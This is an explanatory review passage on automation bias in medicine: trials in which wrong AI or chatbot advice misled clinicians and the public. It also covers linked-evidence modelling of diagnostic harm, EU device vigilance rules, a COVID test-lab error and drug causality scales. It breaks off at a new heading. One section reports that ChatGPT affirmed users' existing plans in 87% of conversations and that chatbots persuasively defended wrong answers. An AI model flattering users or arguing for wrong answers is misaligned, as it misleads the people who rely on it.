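In a widely cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. They believed a new AI product had suggested a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

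These drops are large, but they compare wrong advice with correct advice, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* had this problem. It tested primary care physicians and medical students on 21 images of eardrums, three of which the fictitious AI misdiagnosed. Participants did worse on those three even before they saw the AI's diagnoses, though the gap widened afterwards.

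Other experiments have compared wrong advice with no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than unaided ones. In a randomised study of written cases, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from wrong advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), recommendations from a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

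More recent trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians' top diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

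The 76% understates the damage because it includes three cases with no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice got about 62% of the other three right. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop was presumably larger among those who read the errors. But this trial also compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without advice.

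Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) made that comparison in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. An AI assistant followed every consultation and produced a diagnosis, but the doctors saw the diagnosis in only 140 consultations, chosen at random. The table gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's.

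| The AI's diagnosis was | Doctor could see it | Doctor could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| correct | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The doctors made the same mistake as the AI 40% of the time even when they couldn't see its wrong diagnosis. The AI worked from the same conversation as the doctor, and a misleading case can mislead both, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong output has not necessarily followed it. Seeing the wrong diagnosis raised agreement by 16 percentage points, but this increase was not statistically significant and could be chance. If the effect is real, wrong diagnoses swayed the doctors almost as much as correct ones, which raised agreement by 18 points.

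Experiments that record people's answers before and after AI advice report very different rates of wrong advice changing those answers, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own answer. In 48 cases the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician gave up the right answer.

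Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone went wrong after wrong AI advice, which is close to the 6% to 11% in an earlier review of other medical fields. That 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Calculated the same way, Chanda and colleagues' 35% would be about 2%. The 35% is the relevant figure for an investigator who knows that the advice was wrong and that the doctor started out right.

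Some of the 7% may also be unrelated to the AI. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% cutoff. Experts often disagree about these percentages, and someone whose first estimate was close to the cutoff could easily give one on the other side two weeks later without any advice.

### Members of the public and chatbots

Unlike a risk label, a chatbot can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond when a chatbot argues for a wrong answer. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to defend a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it could argue for a right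 or wrong answer, regardless of its record.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. Participants evidently couldn't tell from the conversations alone which chatbot was reliable. Arguing for the correct answer didn't make a chatbot much more persuasive either, except when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

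These conditions favoured persuasion. People who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, no better than guessing between the two options, and in the first two experiments the final conversation was about the question the participant felt least sure of. Some participants would probably have changed their answers on a second look anyway. Still, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is in much the same position, because they know little about the subject and can't quickly check whether the answer is right.

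An earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), asked 300 people to judge medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Participants rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and said they would be likely to follow them. This shows only what they intended to do. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment, examined real medical visits and found that giving patients access to a chatbot reduced prescribing and increased testing.

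### What makes people more likely to follow advice

Expertise makes people less susceptible to wrong advice, but even the very experienced mammogram readers were influenced by it. Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. But those who were more confident in their final, assisted estimates had relied on the AI more. A doctor who remembers feeling sure about sending the woman home might have felt sure because of the label.

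The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the same experiment, experts under time pressure didn't abandon correct judgements more often, but they gave the AI's advice more weight and made larger errors when they were wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another experiment with pathologists, found that they followed advice more closely when it was near their own first estimate. Time pressure weakened this pattern, possibly because hurried experts accepted the AI's figure whether or not it was close to theirs. Rosbach and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which people relied on automation less under time pressure.

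The form of an explanation seems to matter more than whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three GPT-4 output formats: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that wrong diagnosis too 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for the other two formats. Step-by-step explanations raised overall accuracy by 12 percentage points over working alone.

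However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the radiologists did not all see the same errors. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step explanations was no longer significant.

Citations may be riskier than other kinds of explanation, because they look like independent evidence. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept a right answer in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI, and in 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. The comparison was not randomised, and physicians who were already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have been more likely to think its sources supported it.

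A warning about a specific output can help people resist it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, with planted errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the combined scores of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. Because the group saw both cues together, the trial can't separate the effect of the rating from that of the general accuracy figure.

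It is less clear how much the order of advice and judgement matters. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), summarised in *AI Consilium*, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But both orders could improve average performance and still differ in how often physicians follow wrong advice. Judging first also doesn't remove the AI's influence. The experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues had already made their own estimates, yet the AI's figure affected their final answers nearly as much as those estimates did.

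A tool's past accuracy can raise or lower reliance over time, and most trials do not address this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. They cite other research which found that early mistakes can make people rely on a tool too little later.

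They propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates. Researchers can then compare first-time users with people who, on the same day, have already used the tool for months. Without such data, a one-afternoon experiment may be a poor guide to how a doctor behaves after a year with the tool, because by then the doctor may have stopped checking its advice or stopped reading it.

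### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

This can coexist with automation bias in the same people. On 171 occasions in Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician was wrong and the AI was right, and on 61 of those (36%) the physician didn't adopt the correct answer. Physicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one at almost the same rate (35%). But because the AI was usually right, the 61 missed corrections far outnumbered the 17 errors it introduced.

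How often doctors reject advice matters for attribution even when the tool was wrong, because comparing its output with correct advice requires estimating how often doctors would have followed the correct advice. The invented emergency department figures assumed that doctors would scan 95% of patients labeled "high risk". If they scanned only 80%, the chance that the wrong label changed the decision would fall from 93% to 73%, and the chance that it made the difference to the woman's survival would fall from 75% to 59%.

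### From a share of doctors to one doctor

In 29 of Cusacovich and colleagues' consultations, a doctor gave the wrong diagnosis that the AI had displayed. If doctors would have made the same mistake in 40% of the 51 consultations without seeing the diagnosis, about 21 of the 29 errors would have happened anyway. The display made the difference in the other eight or so, or 29% of the errors. This share is an excess fraction, so without monotonicity it is only a lower limit. It also assumes that the 16-point difference was not due to chance.

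Nobody can tell from these results which eight consultations they were. Before-and-after experiments can identify the individual cases because they record each participant's first answer. Such a record seldom exists in ordinary practice, so an investigator may have to ask the doctor.

People's own reports of whether advice changed their minds are weak evidence of whether it changed their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Those who talked to ChatGPT found the advice much more convincing than those who talked to a person, and reported that it had changed their minds slightly more. But the average donation was about £26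 after ChatGPT's advice, £28 after a person's and £30 with no advice, and none of the differences was significant.

The advice may still have changed some decisions, leading some people to give more and others to give less. But how persuaded people felt was a poor guide to what the groups did. ChatGPT affirmed the person's existing plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who receives such support might sincerely credit the chatbot with a decision they had already made.

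The same problem affects surveys of whether people follow AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which participants had 20-minute conversations with a chatbot and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Their reports may be accurate, but they could have done the same without the advice. After a death, the people involved also have reasons to slant their accounts. A doctor might blame the tool to share responsibility, or might deny relying on it for fear of looking careless.

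A note of what the doctor intended before the label appeared would be better evidence, because it could be compared with what the same doctor decided afterward. In *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, Angioni and Di Bello (2026) suggest that software should sometimes prompt clinicians for such a note before showing its output. The clinician might enter a leading diagnosis, a dangerous diagnosis that shouldn't be missed, or a planned action. The prompt would appear in risky cases and in a random sample of routine ones, and clinicians could skip it when they had no time.

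Angioni and Di Bello also propose that hospitals review risky cases in which the clinician did *not* override the AI. Agreement can mean that the clinician checked a correct output or had stopped checking. They say their whole proposal still needs testing.

If there is no note for the case itself, the doctor's other cases can help. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a tool can record its output for some patients without displaying it. If this doctor scanned 60% of patients when a "low risk" label was hidden and 25% of similar patients when it was visible, the investigator would no longer have to assume that the doctor behaves like the average participant in a trial. Asking the doctor to decide again from the woman's chart, without the label, would be less useful because the doctor now knows that she had a clot.

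## How test results cause harm through the decisions they inform

Doctors and regulators faced this problem long before AI. A blood test injures people mostly through what is done about its result, so finding out whether a test helps or hurts patients requires following the result through someone's decision. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* recounts that in 1977 Fineberg and colleagues studied how brain CT scans affected doctors' treatment plans, and that they called this effect only a "way-station" on the path to the patient's outcome.

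### The pathway from test to outcome

Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, mapped the path from a test to its effect on the patient, using a large collection of trials that randomly assigned patients to different tests and followed them through treatment. Harm can arise at any step on this path. Someone carries out the test, and it produces a result. A clinician interprets the result, weighs it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis and chooses a treatment, and the patient either improves or doesn't.

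A medical test can injure the patient directly. To find out whether breast cancer has spread, surgeons can clear the lymph nodes from the armpit or remove only those nearest the tumour, and clearing the armpit causes much more swelling and numbness. Software that reads a patient's record carries no comparable physical risk.

A false negative may leave an ill patient untreated, and a false positive may lead to unnecessary treatment or further tests for a healthy one. In a trial of tests for early bladder cancer, a fluorescent technique found many more lesions than ordinary white light. Doctors treated the lesions straight away, and the cancer came back less often. White light's false negatives had evidently been harming patients, though the harm would have been hard to see in any single patient.

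Some tests give no usable answer. Patients with acute chest pain who had an exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken during exertion, were more likely to go on to coronary angiography than those who had a stress ultrasound of the heart, because the tracing was more often inconclusive. Angiography involves threading a tube into the arteries, so an unclear result exposed some patients to a risk they would have avoided with a clear one.

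A correct result can also arrive too late. For patients who caught pneumonia on a ventilator, a rapid test of which antibiotics would work gave results an average of 2.8 days sooner than the standard test. Patients given the rapid test had fewer days of fever and spent fewer days on the ventilator. But a faster result helps only if the clinician acts on it. When laboratories added PCR, a faster genetic test, to the usual way of telling viral from bacterial chest infections, patients got treatment no sooner, because their doctors wouldn't rely on PCR alone and waited for the bacterial results.

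In one study, doctors used PET scans to help decide whether to operate on lung cancer. The scans identified patients whose cancer had spread too far for an operation to help, but surgeons still preferred to confirm this with the usual operative procedure, so no fewer patients had their chests opened. The researchers could explain this result because they had recorded what the doctors did after each scan. Without those records, they might have concluded that the scans were no good.

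The final step depends on how well the treatment works and whether the patient accepts it. If no treatment works, a false negative does little to shorten the patient's life. Even a true positive may achieve nothing if a bad experience of testing has made the patient distrust the diagnosis.

### Harm from true results

Patients can come to harm even when every test result is correct. The clearest example is what epidemiologists call overdiagnosis, in which a test finds a real abnormality that would never have caused trouble. Some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else first, and removing one exposes the patient to the risks of surgery with no benefit.

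Simply learning a test result can harm a patient. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a study in which patients with lower back pain reported more pain and worse health after an X-ray than after a consultation without one. They suggest that the X-rays showed harmless irregularities, which gave patients an explanation for their pain and encouraged them to behave as if they were ill. An early diagnosis can also cause distress, particularly if there is no effective treatment.

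Whether the X-ray did harm depends on what it is compared with. It left these patients worse off than no X-ray would have, but no worse off than a correct result would have, because the result was correct. An investigator who looks only for errors will therefore miss this kind of harm, and would also miss it if an AI tool caused it by accurately flagging trivial findings.

### Linked evidence, with an example

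A randomised trial could measure the whole pathway at once, but Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012) point out in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* that researchers rarely run one for a diagnostic test. One reason, according to *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests*, is that the technology has often changed by the time the trial ends.

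Analysts can instead use linked-evidence modelling, which combines separate studies of the test's accuracy, what doctors do with the results and how well the treatment works. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* lists NICE in England and the Medical Services Advisory Committee in Australia among the bodies that use linked evidence, while Germany's IQWiG mainly relies on direct evidence. Some analysts explain in words how each step leads to the next, and others put a number on each step and multiply the numbers.

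Suppose a hospital replaces its blood test for clots with a quicker one (again, all figures are invented). Of every 1,000 patients tested, 100 have a clot. The old test misses 5 of these clots and the new one misses 15. Doctors treat every patient whose clot the test detects. When the test misses a clot, they send the patient home untreated 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, they order a scan anyway and find the clot. Clots kill 25% of untreated patients and 5% of treated ones.

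Extra deaths = extra missed clots × share that go untreated × added risk of death without treatment

= 10 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 1.6 per 1,000 patients tested

| Per 1,000 patients tested | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Clots the test misses | 5 | 15 |
| Missed clots that go untreated | 4 | 12 |
| Deaths among patients with clots | 5.8 | 7.4 |

A full model would also count the new test's benefit to people without clots. Suppose it gives 90 fewer false positives per 1,000 patients, and doctors would have put a tenth of those people on blood thinners. Nine people then avoid needless treatment. If the drugs cause serious bleeding in 5% of people, the new test prevents about 0.45 serious bleeds, too few to make up for 1.6 deaths.

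The 1.6 figure compares the new test with the old one. Compared with a test that never missed a clot, the new test leads to 2.4 more deaths per 1,000 (12 × 0.20). Neither figure applies to an individual death. Assuming monotonicity, the chance that treatment would have saved a patient who died untreated after a false negative is 80% (1 − 0.05 / 0.25).

### When the chain of estimates breaks

The product is most trustworthy when the two tests differ only in accuracy, doctors respond to the result in a settled way, and trials have measured the treatment's effect in the same kind of patient. Each link can fail for different reasons, and *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* found no clear consensus on what to do when direct evidence is missing.

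The death rates with and without treatment may come from patients unlike those whose clots the new test misses. Suppose the ten clots that only the new test misses are all small, and that small clots kill 6% of untreated patients and 4% of treated ones. Extra deaths then fall from 1.6 to 0.16 per 1,000, although the test's accuracy is unchanged.

Doctors may not respond to test results as an analyst expects. An analyst who assumed that surgeons would act on the lung cancer scans would have wrongly predicted fewer operations.

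The steps may also depend on each other, as they could for the woman in the emergency department. If doctors override false negatives mostly in the patients who look sickest, fewer people die than the model predicts.

The test may affect health in a way the model leaves out, as the back X-rays did. Small errors also build up. If each of the three numbers in the example is 25% too high, the answer is almost twice what it should be.

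### Indirect harm in European device law

European law recognizes that a laboratory test can harm someone through the medical decision it informs. *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the IVDR, covers tests on specimens such as blood and tissue, including the software for them. Its definition of an "incident" includes malfunctions, errors due to poor design, inadequate information from the manufacturer, and harm that follows when someone relies on the device's information or results to make a medical decision, to act or to hold back. In studies of a test's performance, an "inappropriate patient management decision" is itself an adverse event, so researchers may have to record one even if no one has fallen ill.

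Most other medical devices come under a sister regulation, the MDR. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), also known as MDCG 2023-3, is guidance from a group of EU national representatives on when manufacturers must report problems. As it explains, an incident under the MDR is a malfunction or deterioration, a use error due to the design, inadequate information or an undesirable side effect. The definition doesn't mention decisions. They come in only when someone judges how serious the incident was, because an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" led to death or a serious decline in health, or might have done so. (The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase.)

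Under the IVDR, harm from a decision can itself count as an incident, while under the MDR an investigator first has to find something wrong with the device or its instructions. The emergency department tool would presumably fall under the MDR because it reads records and vital signs, not specimens. Software that examines slides of tumour tissue would fall under the IVDR. MDCG describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as the manufacturer intended, and one false "low risk" result from a tool that is as accurate as advertised doesn't clearly qualify.

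The 2023 guidance covered only the MDR but already gave examples of indirect harm: misdiagnosis, late diagnosis, treatment that is late, inappropriate or absent, and transfusion of the wrong material. In November 2024, MDCG extended the guidance to laboratory tests and added question 8, on what the IVDR means by harm from a medical decision. According to the answer, which Casus Consulting (2024) reproduces, the harm follows from a decision someone makes using the device's incorrect information or results, and the device does not physically cause it. In the guidance's example, a test that is not accurate enough leads a health professional to make the wrong decision, and the patient receives inappropriate treatment and becomes seriously worse. A footnote adds that with some devices, such as self-tests, the patient makes the decision. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own rash is likewise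 both the patient and the person deciding what to do.

The revision also added an example that applies to other devices. In it, a blood pressure monitor shows wrong readings, its user gives the wrong dose of medication as a result, and the patient's health seriously deteriorates.

Question 8 covers only *incorrect* information or results, although the regulation's definition has no such limit. Needless surgery after a true result could arguably count as an incident under the regulation's wording, but not under MDCG's reading. The guidance isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle which reading is correct.

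Question 9, also new, covers errors that the manufacturer predicted. *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance to comply with MDR/IVDR* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the manufacturer must state in the product information how often to expect wrong results, and that the test's benefits must outweigh them. The manufacturer then reports these errors as trends rather than individually. Errors outside the stated performance count as incidents. If the manufacturer can't show in time that a potentially serious error was expected, it must treat the error as a serious incident.

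The guidance requires much less proof of causation than the but-for test. A manufacturer has to report a serious incident if a causal link is "reasonably possible", meaning it cannot reasonably rule out the device as a contributory cause. The manufacturer should consider medical plausibility, the opinions of health professionals and similar past incidents, and must report if in doubt. This is a sensible rule for flagging possible harm, but a report is not a finding that the device caused harm.

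Manufacturers have to consider near misses too. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) advises them to record what might reasonably have happened without a clinician's intervention, an alarm or luck. For a test, this means considering what the wrong result could have led to if nothing had protected the patient.

These definitions may survive the current reforms. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify both regulations, as published by the Council of the European Union, does not change the IVDR's definition of an incident. The European Parliament is due to vote on the simplification in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

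### Wrong COVID-19 results from one laboratory

In September 2021, Immensa's private laboratory in Wolverhampton began processing COVID-19 PCR tests under a new contract with NHS Test and Trace. Lab News' *Lab’s failures led to nearly 40,000 false negative COVID tests, says UKHSA* (2022) reports that the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) suspended testing there on 12 October after complaints of inaccurate results. Staff had set the wrong thresholds for separating positive from negative results, and the laboratory had issued nearly 40,000 false negatives.

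Some of the people affected had already tested positive on a rapid lateral flow test. Official guidance told people in that position to confirm the result with a PCR test, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), so they had good reason to believe the PCR. The same evidence suggests that many people with false negatives would have gone to school or work thinking they were safe. Those who trusted a wrong PCR result over an earlier positive test were following official advice, although in another setting this might look like automation bias.

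The conflict between the two tests also exposed the error. *Study‐design in pandemics* explains how with illustrative figures. Suppose PCR normally contradicts 8% of positive lateral flow tests, and the national figure rises to 12%. If the whole rise comes from areas with a tenth of the tests, the figure there must have risen to nearly 50%. A modest change in the national average could therefore hide an obvious local one. Even so, officials took more than a week after announcing an investigation to trace the problem to its source.

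UKHSA then estimated that the false negatives had led to about 55,000 additional infections, about 680 additional hospital admissions and just over 20 additional deaths in the most affected areas, according to ITV News' *Investigators estimate 20 deaths and 55,000 infections linked to blunder* (2022). UKHSA also estimated that each person with a false negative infected around two others on average. That would make nearly 80,000 infections, so the 55,000 presumably excludes those that would have happened even with a correct result.

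The evidence is strongest at the start of this chain. Investigators identified the faulty thresholds, but the figures for infections, admissions and deaths are estimates of how many the error added. Nobody can use these estimates to identify the 20 people who died. Because the harm spread by infection, many of them had probably never had a wrong result themselves. A family trying to show that the laboratory's error killed a relative would need evidence of who infected that person, and of whether that contact would have stayed at home after a positive result.

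### What carries over to AI advice

Most of this pathway also applies to advisory AI. A wrong "low risk" label works like a false negative, a correct warning that a doctor ignores works like the PET scans, and an accurate flag can lead to needless treatment. Immensa's mistake has a close parallel in tools that turn probabilities into labels, where a badly chosen cut-off will produce misleading labels from sound probabilities. The earlier calculation for the woman with chest pain was a small linked-evidence model.

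A blood test supplies a measurement that the doctor couldn't get by examining the patient, but an AI tool that reads the chart works mostly from information the doctor already has. The doctor could therefore have reached the same wrong conclusion alone, as often happened in the simulated consultations in Spain.

A test leaves the diagnosis and treatment to the doctor, whereas an AI system may recommend what to do. A recommendation can't be judged on accuracy alone, because it also depends on which risks are worth taking. A tool could correctly estimate a 4% chance of a clot and still give bad advice by recommending against a scan. An investigator would have to check the estimate and the recommendation separately, but the file might contain only the recommendation.

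AI systems can also change more quickly than the evidence about them. An update to an AI model can change which patients it gets wrong, so a study of last year's version may be a poor guide to the output a doctor saw last week. Test makers update their software too, and MDCG's guidance lists returning to an earlier version as one way to correct a safety problem. A laboratory can often retest a stored blood sample, but to repeat an AI's output, a hospital needs the original input and the version that was running at the time, and even then a chatbot may give a different answer.

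Of the differences between laboratory tests and chatbots, conversation is the hardest to handle in a linked-evidence model. Unlike a laboratory result, a chatbot's answer depends on how the person describes the problem, and the chatbot can then argue for that answer. Two people with the same rash may get different advice, delivered more or less persuasively. Analysts therefore can't start the chain with a single error rate and then apply a separate figure for how many people act on an error, because the same conversation affects both. They would have to measure the two together by looking at what people decide after whole conversations.

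## Drug-safety causality scales and how they transfer to AI advice

A linked-evidence model estimates how many people a tool harms, but an investigator explaining a single death also needs a way to grade that one case. Drug-safety assessors have long made such judgments, for example when a patient develops liver failure after taking a drug. Many use a causality scale, a fixed set of questions or criteria for grading how likely it is that a suspected cause produced an adverse event.

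### The Naranjo scale

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) introduced one of the two most widely used causality scales. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do previous conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
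| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 6. Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in the blood or other fluids at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
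| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Totals run from −4 to +13. A reaction is "definite" at 9 or more, "probable" at 5 to 8, "possible" at 1 to 4, and "doubtful" at 0 or less. "Possible" is easy to reach, because a patient who took the drug before falling ill gets 2 points from question 2.

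Question 3 covers dechallenge (withdrawing a suspected cause to see whether the effect stops), and Question 4 covers rechallenge (reintroducing it to see whether the effect returns).

Naranjo and colleagues excluded treatment failures from their definition of an adverse reaction. That definition fits AI advice poorly, because a false "low risk" label is more like a drug that didn't work than one that poisoned the patient.

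### Categories, expert judgement and Bayesian methods

The other widely used scale, WHO-UMC, comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization. The assessor uses criteria to pick the category that best fits the case, rather than adding up points. *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) summarises these criteria.

| Category | Timing | Disease or other drugs | Withdrawal and rechallenge |
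|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | plausible | cannot explain the event | plausible response to withdrawal; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable or likely | reasonable | unlikely to explain it | reasonable response to withdrawal; rechallenge not required |
| Possible | reasonable | could also explain it | information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | makes a link improbable | offer a plausible explanation | no criterion |
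| Conditional or unclassified | the assessor needs more data or is still examining it | | |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it | | |

For "certain", the event must also be a specific medical disorder or a recognised effect of the drug.

These categories can cover harm from treatment that failed. *Drug-Related Hospital Admissions via the Department of Emergency Medicine*, a Czech study, applied them to 202 drug-related events, 50 of which concerned treatment effectiveness. For those 50, the assessors could look at how the patient responded to starting a drug rather than to stopping one. They rated 23 of the 50 as probable. They rated none of the 202 as certain, partly because doctors had almost never tried a rechallenge.

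To choose a WHO-UMC category, an assessor uses expert judgement to weigh everything known about the case, and the guidelines are deliberately not explicit about how to do this. The Naranjo scale uses points to weight the evidence, but Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) point out in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* that nobody has ever justified those points or the boundaries between the score bands.

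Bayesian methods do the weighing with probabilities. According to Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, the assessor starts from epidemiological data, updates the result with the evidence in the case, and can consider several possible causes at once. Each finding changes the odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the finding if the drug was responsible / chance of the finding if it wasn't)

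In the emergency department example, the odds that the label changed the doctor's decision were 35 to 40. Suppose a log shows that the doctor clicked on the label for details, and that doctors do this twice as often when the label changes their decision as when it doesn't. The odds then become 70 to 40, a probability of 64%. If the hospital kept no log, the odds don't change. The Naranjo scale handles missing information less well, because on six of its ten questions "don't know" scores the same as "no".

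The weakness of the Bayesian approach is that someone has to supply the "twice as often" figure. There may be data for common drug reactions, but such figures hardly exist yet for AI advice.

### How often assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

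Kappa is 1 if two assessors always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 published case reports. When the assessors had only verbal definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful", kappa between pairs of assessors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with the scale, and kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. Question 5, on alternative causes, produced the most disagreement.

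Ordinary hospital cases have been harder to assess. Gallagher and colleagues had seven assessors use the Naranjo scale on 40 suspected reactions in children admitted to hospital, and later on 40 more. Kappa was 0.45 for the first set and 0.44 for the second. Only 12 of the 560 assessments were "definite". Some cases, such as repeated episodes of fever and low white cell counts during chemotherapy, missed that category even though every investigator thought the drug was definitely responsible.

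They designed a flowchart, the Liverpool tool, to replace the scale, and kappa rose to 0.60 on the second set of cases. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, couldn't reproduce this. Their four assessors in Cape Town judged 48 cases, with two assessors applying each method to each case. Kappa was 0.27 for the Liverpool tool and 0.61 for the looser WHO-UMC categories. With both methods, one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely".

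Experts seem to agree more when they discuss the criteria beforehand. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, three experts using the WHO-UMC criteria missed their agreement target in a pilot. After discussing how to read the criteria, they reached a kappa of 0.64 in a second pilot and 0.76 in the main study. Without such preparation, agreement can be poor. Applied Clinical Trials reports that four experts assessing serious adverse events in lung cancer patients all agreed on causality in only 32% of cases.

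Methods also disagree with each other. *Hospitalizations Due to Adverse Drug Events in the Elderly* compared a research team's judgement with a customised Naranjo scale on 290 hospital admissions. The two methods agreed mainly on when a drug was not to blame. Both rated 217 admissions "doubtful", but only six were "probable" on both.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the assessors were right. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that their assessors could all have been wrong, since no independent standard exists. They checked the scale against the consensus of three experts who were also among its authors.

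Assessors of AI advice would probably agree with each other less than drug assessors do, at least at first. Drug assessors disagree most about alternative causes, and AI advice always has one, because the doctor's own judgement could have caused the harm.

### Translating the criteria

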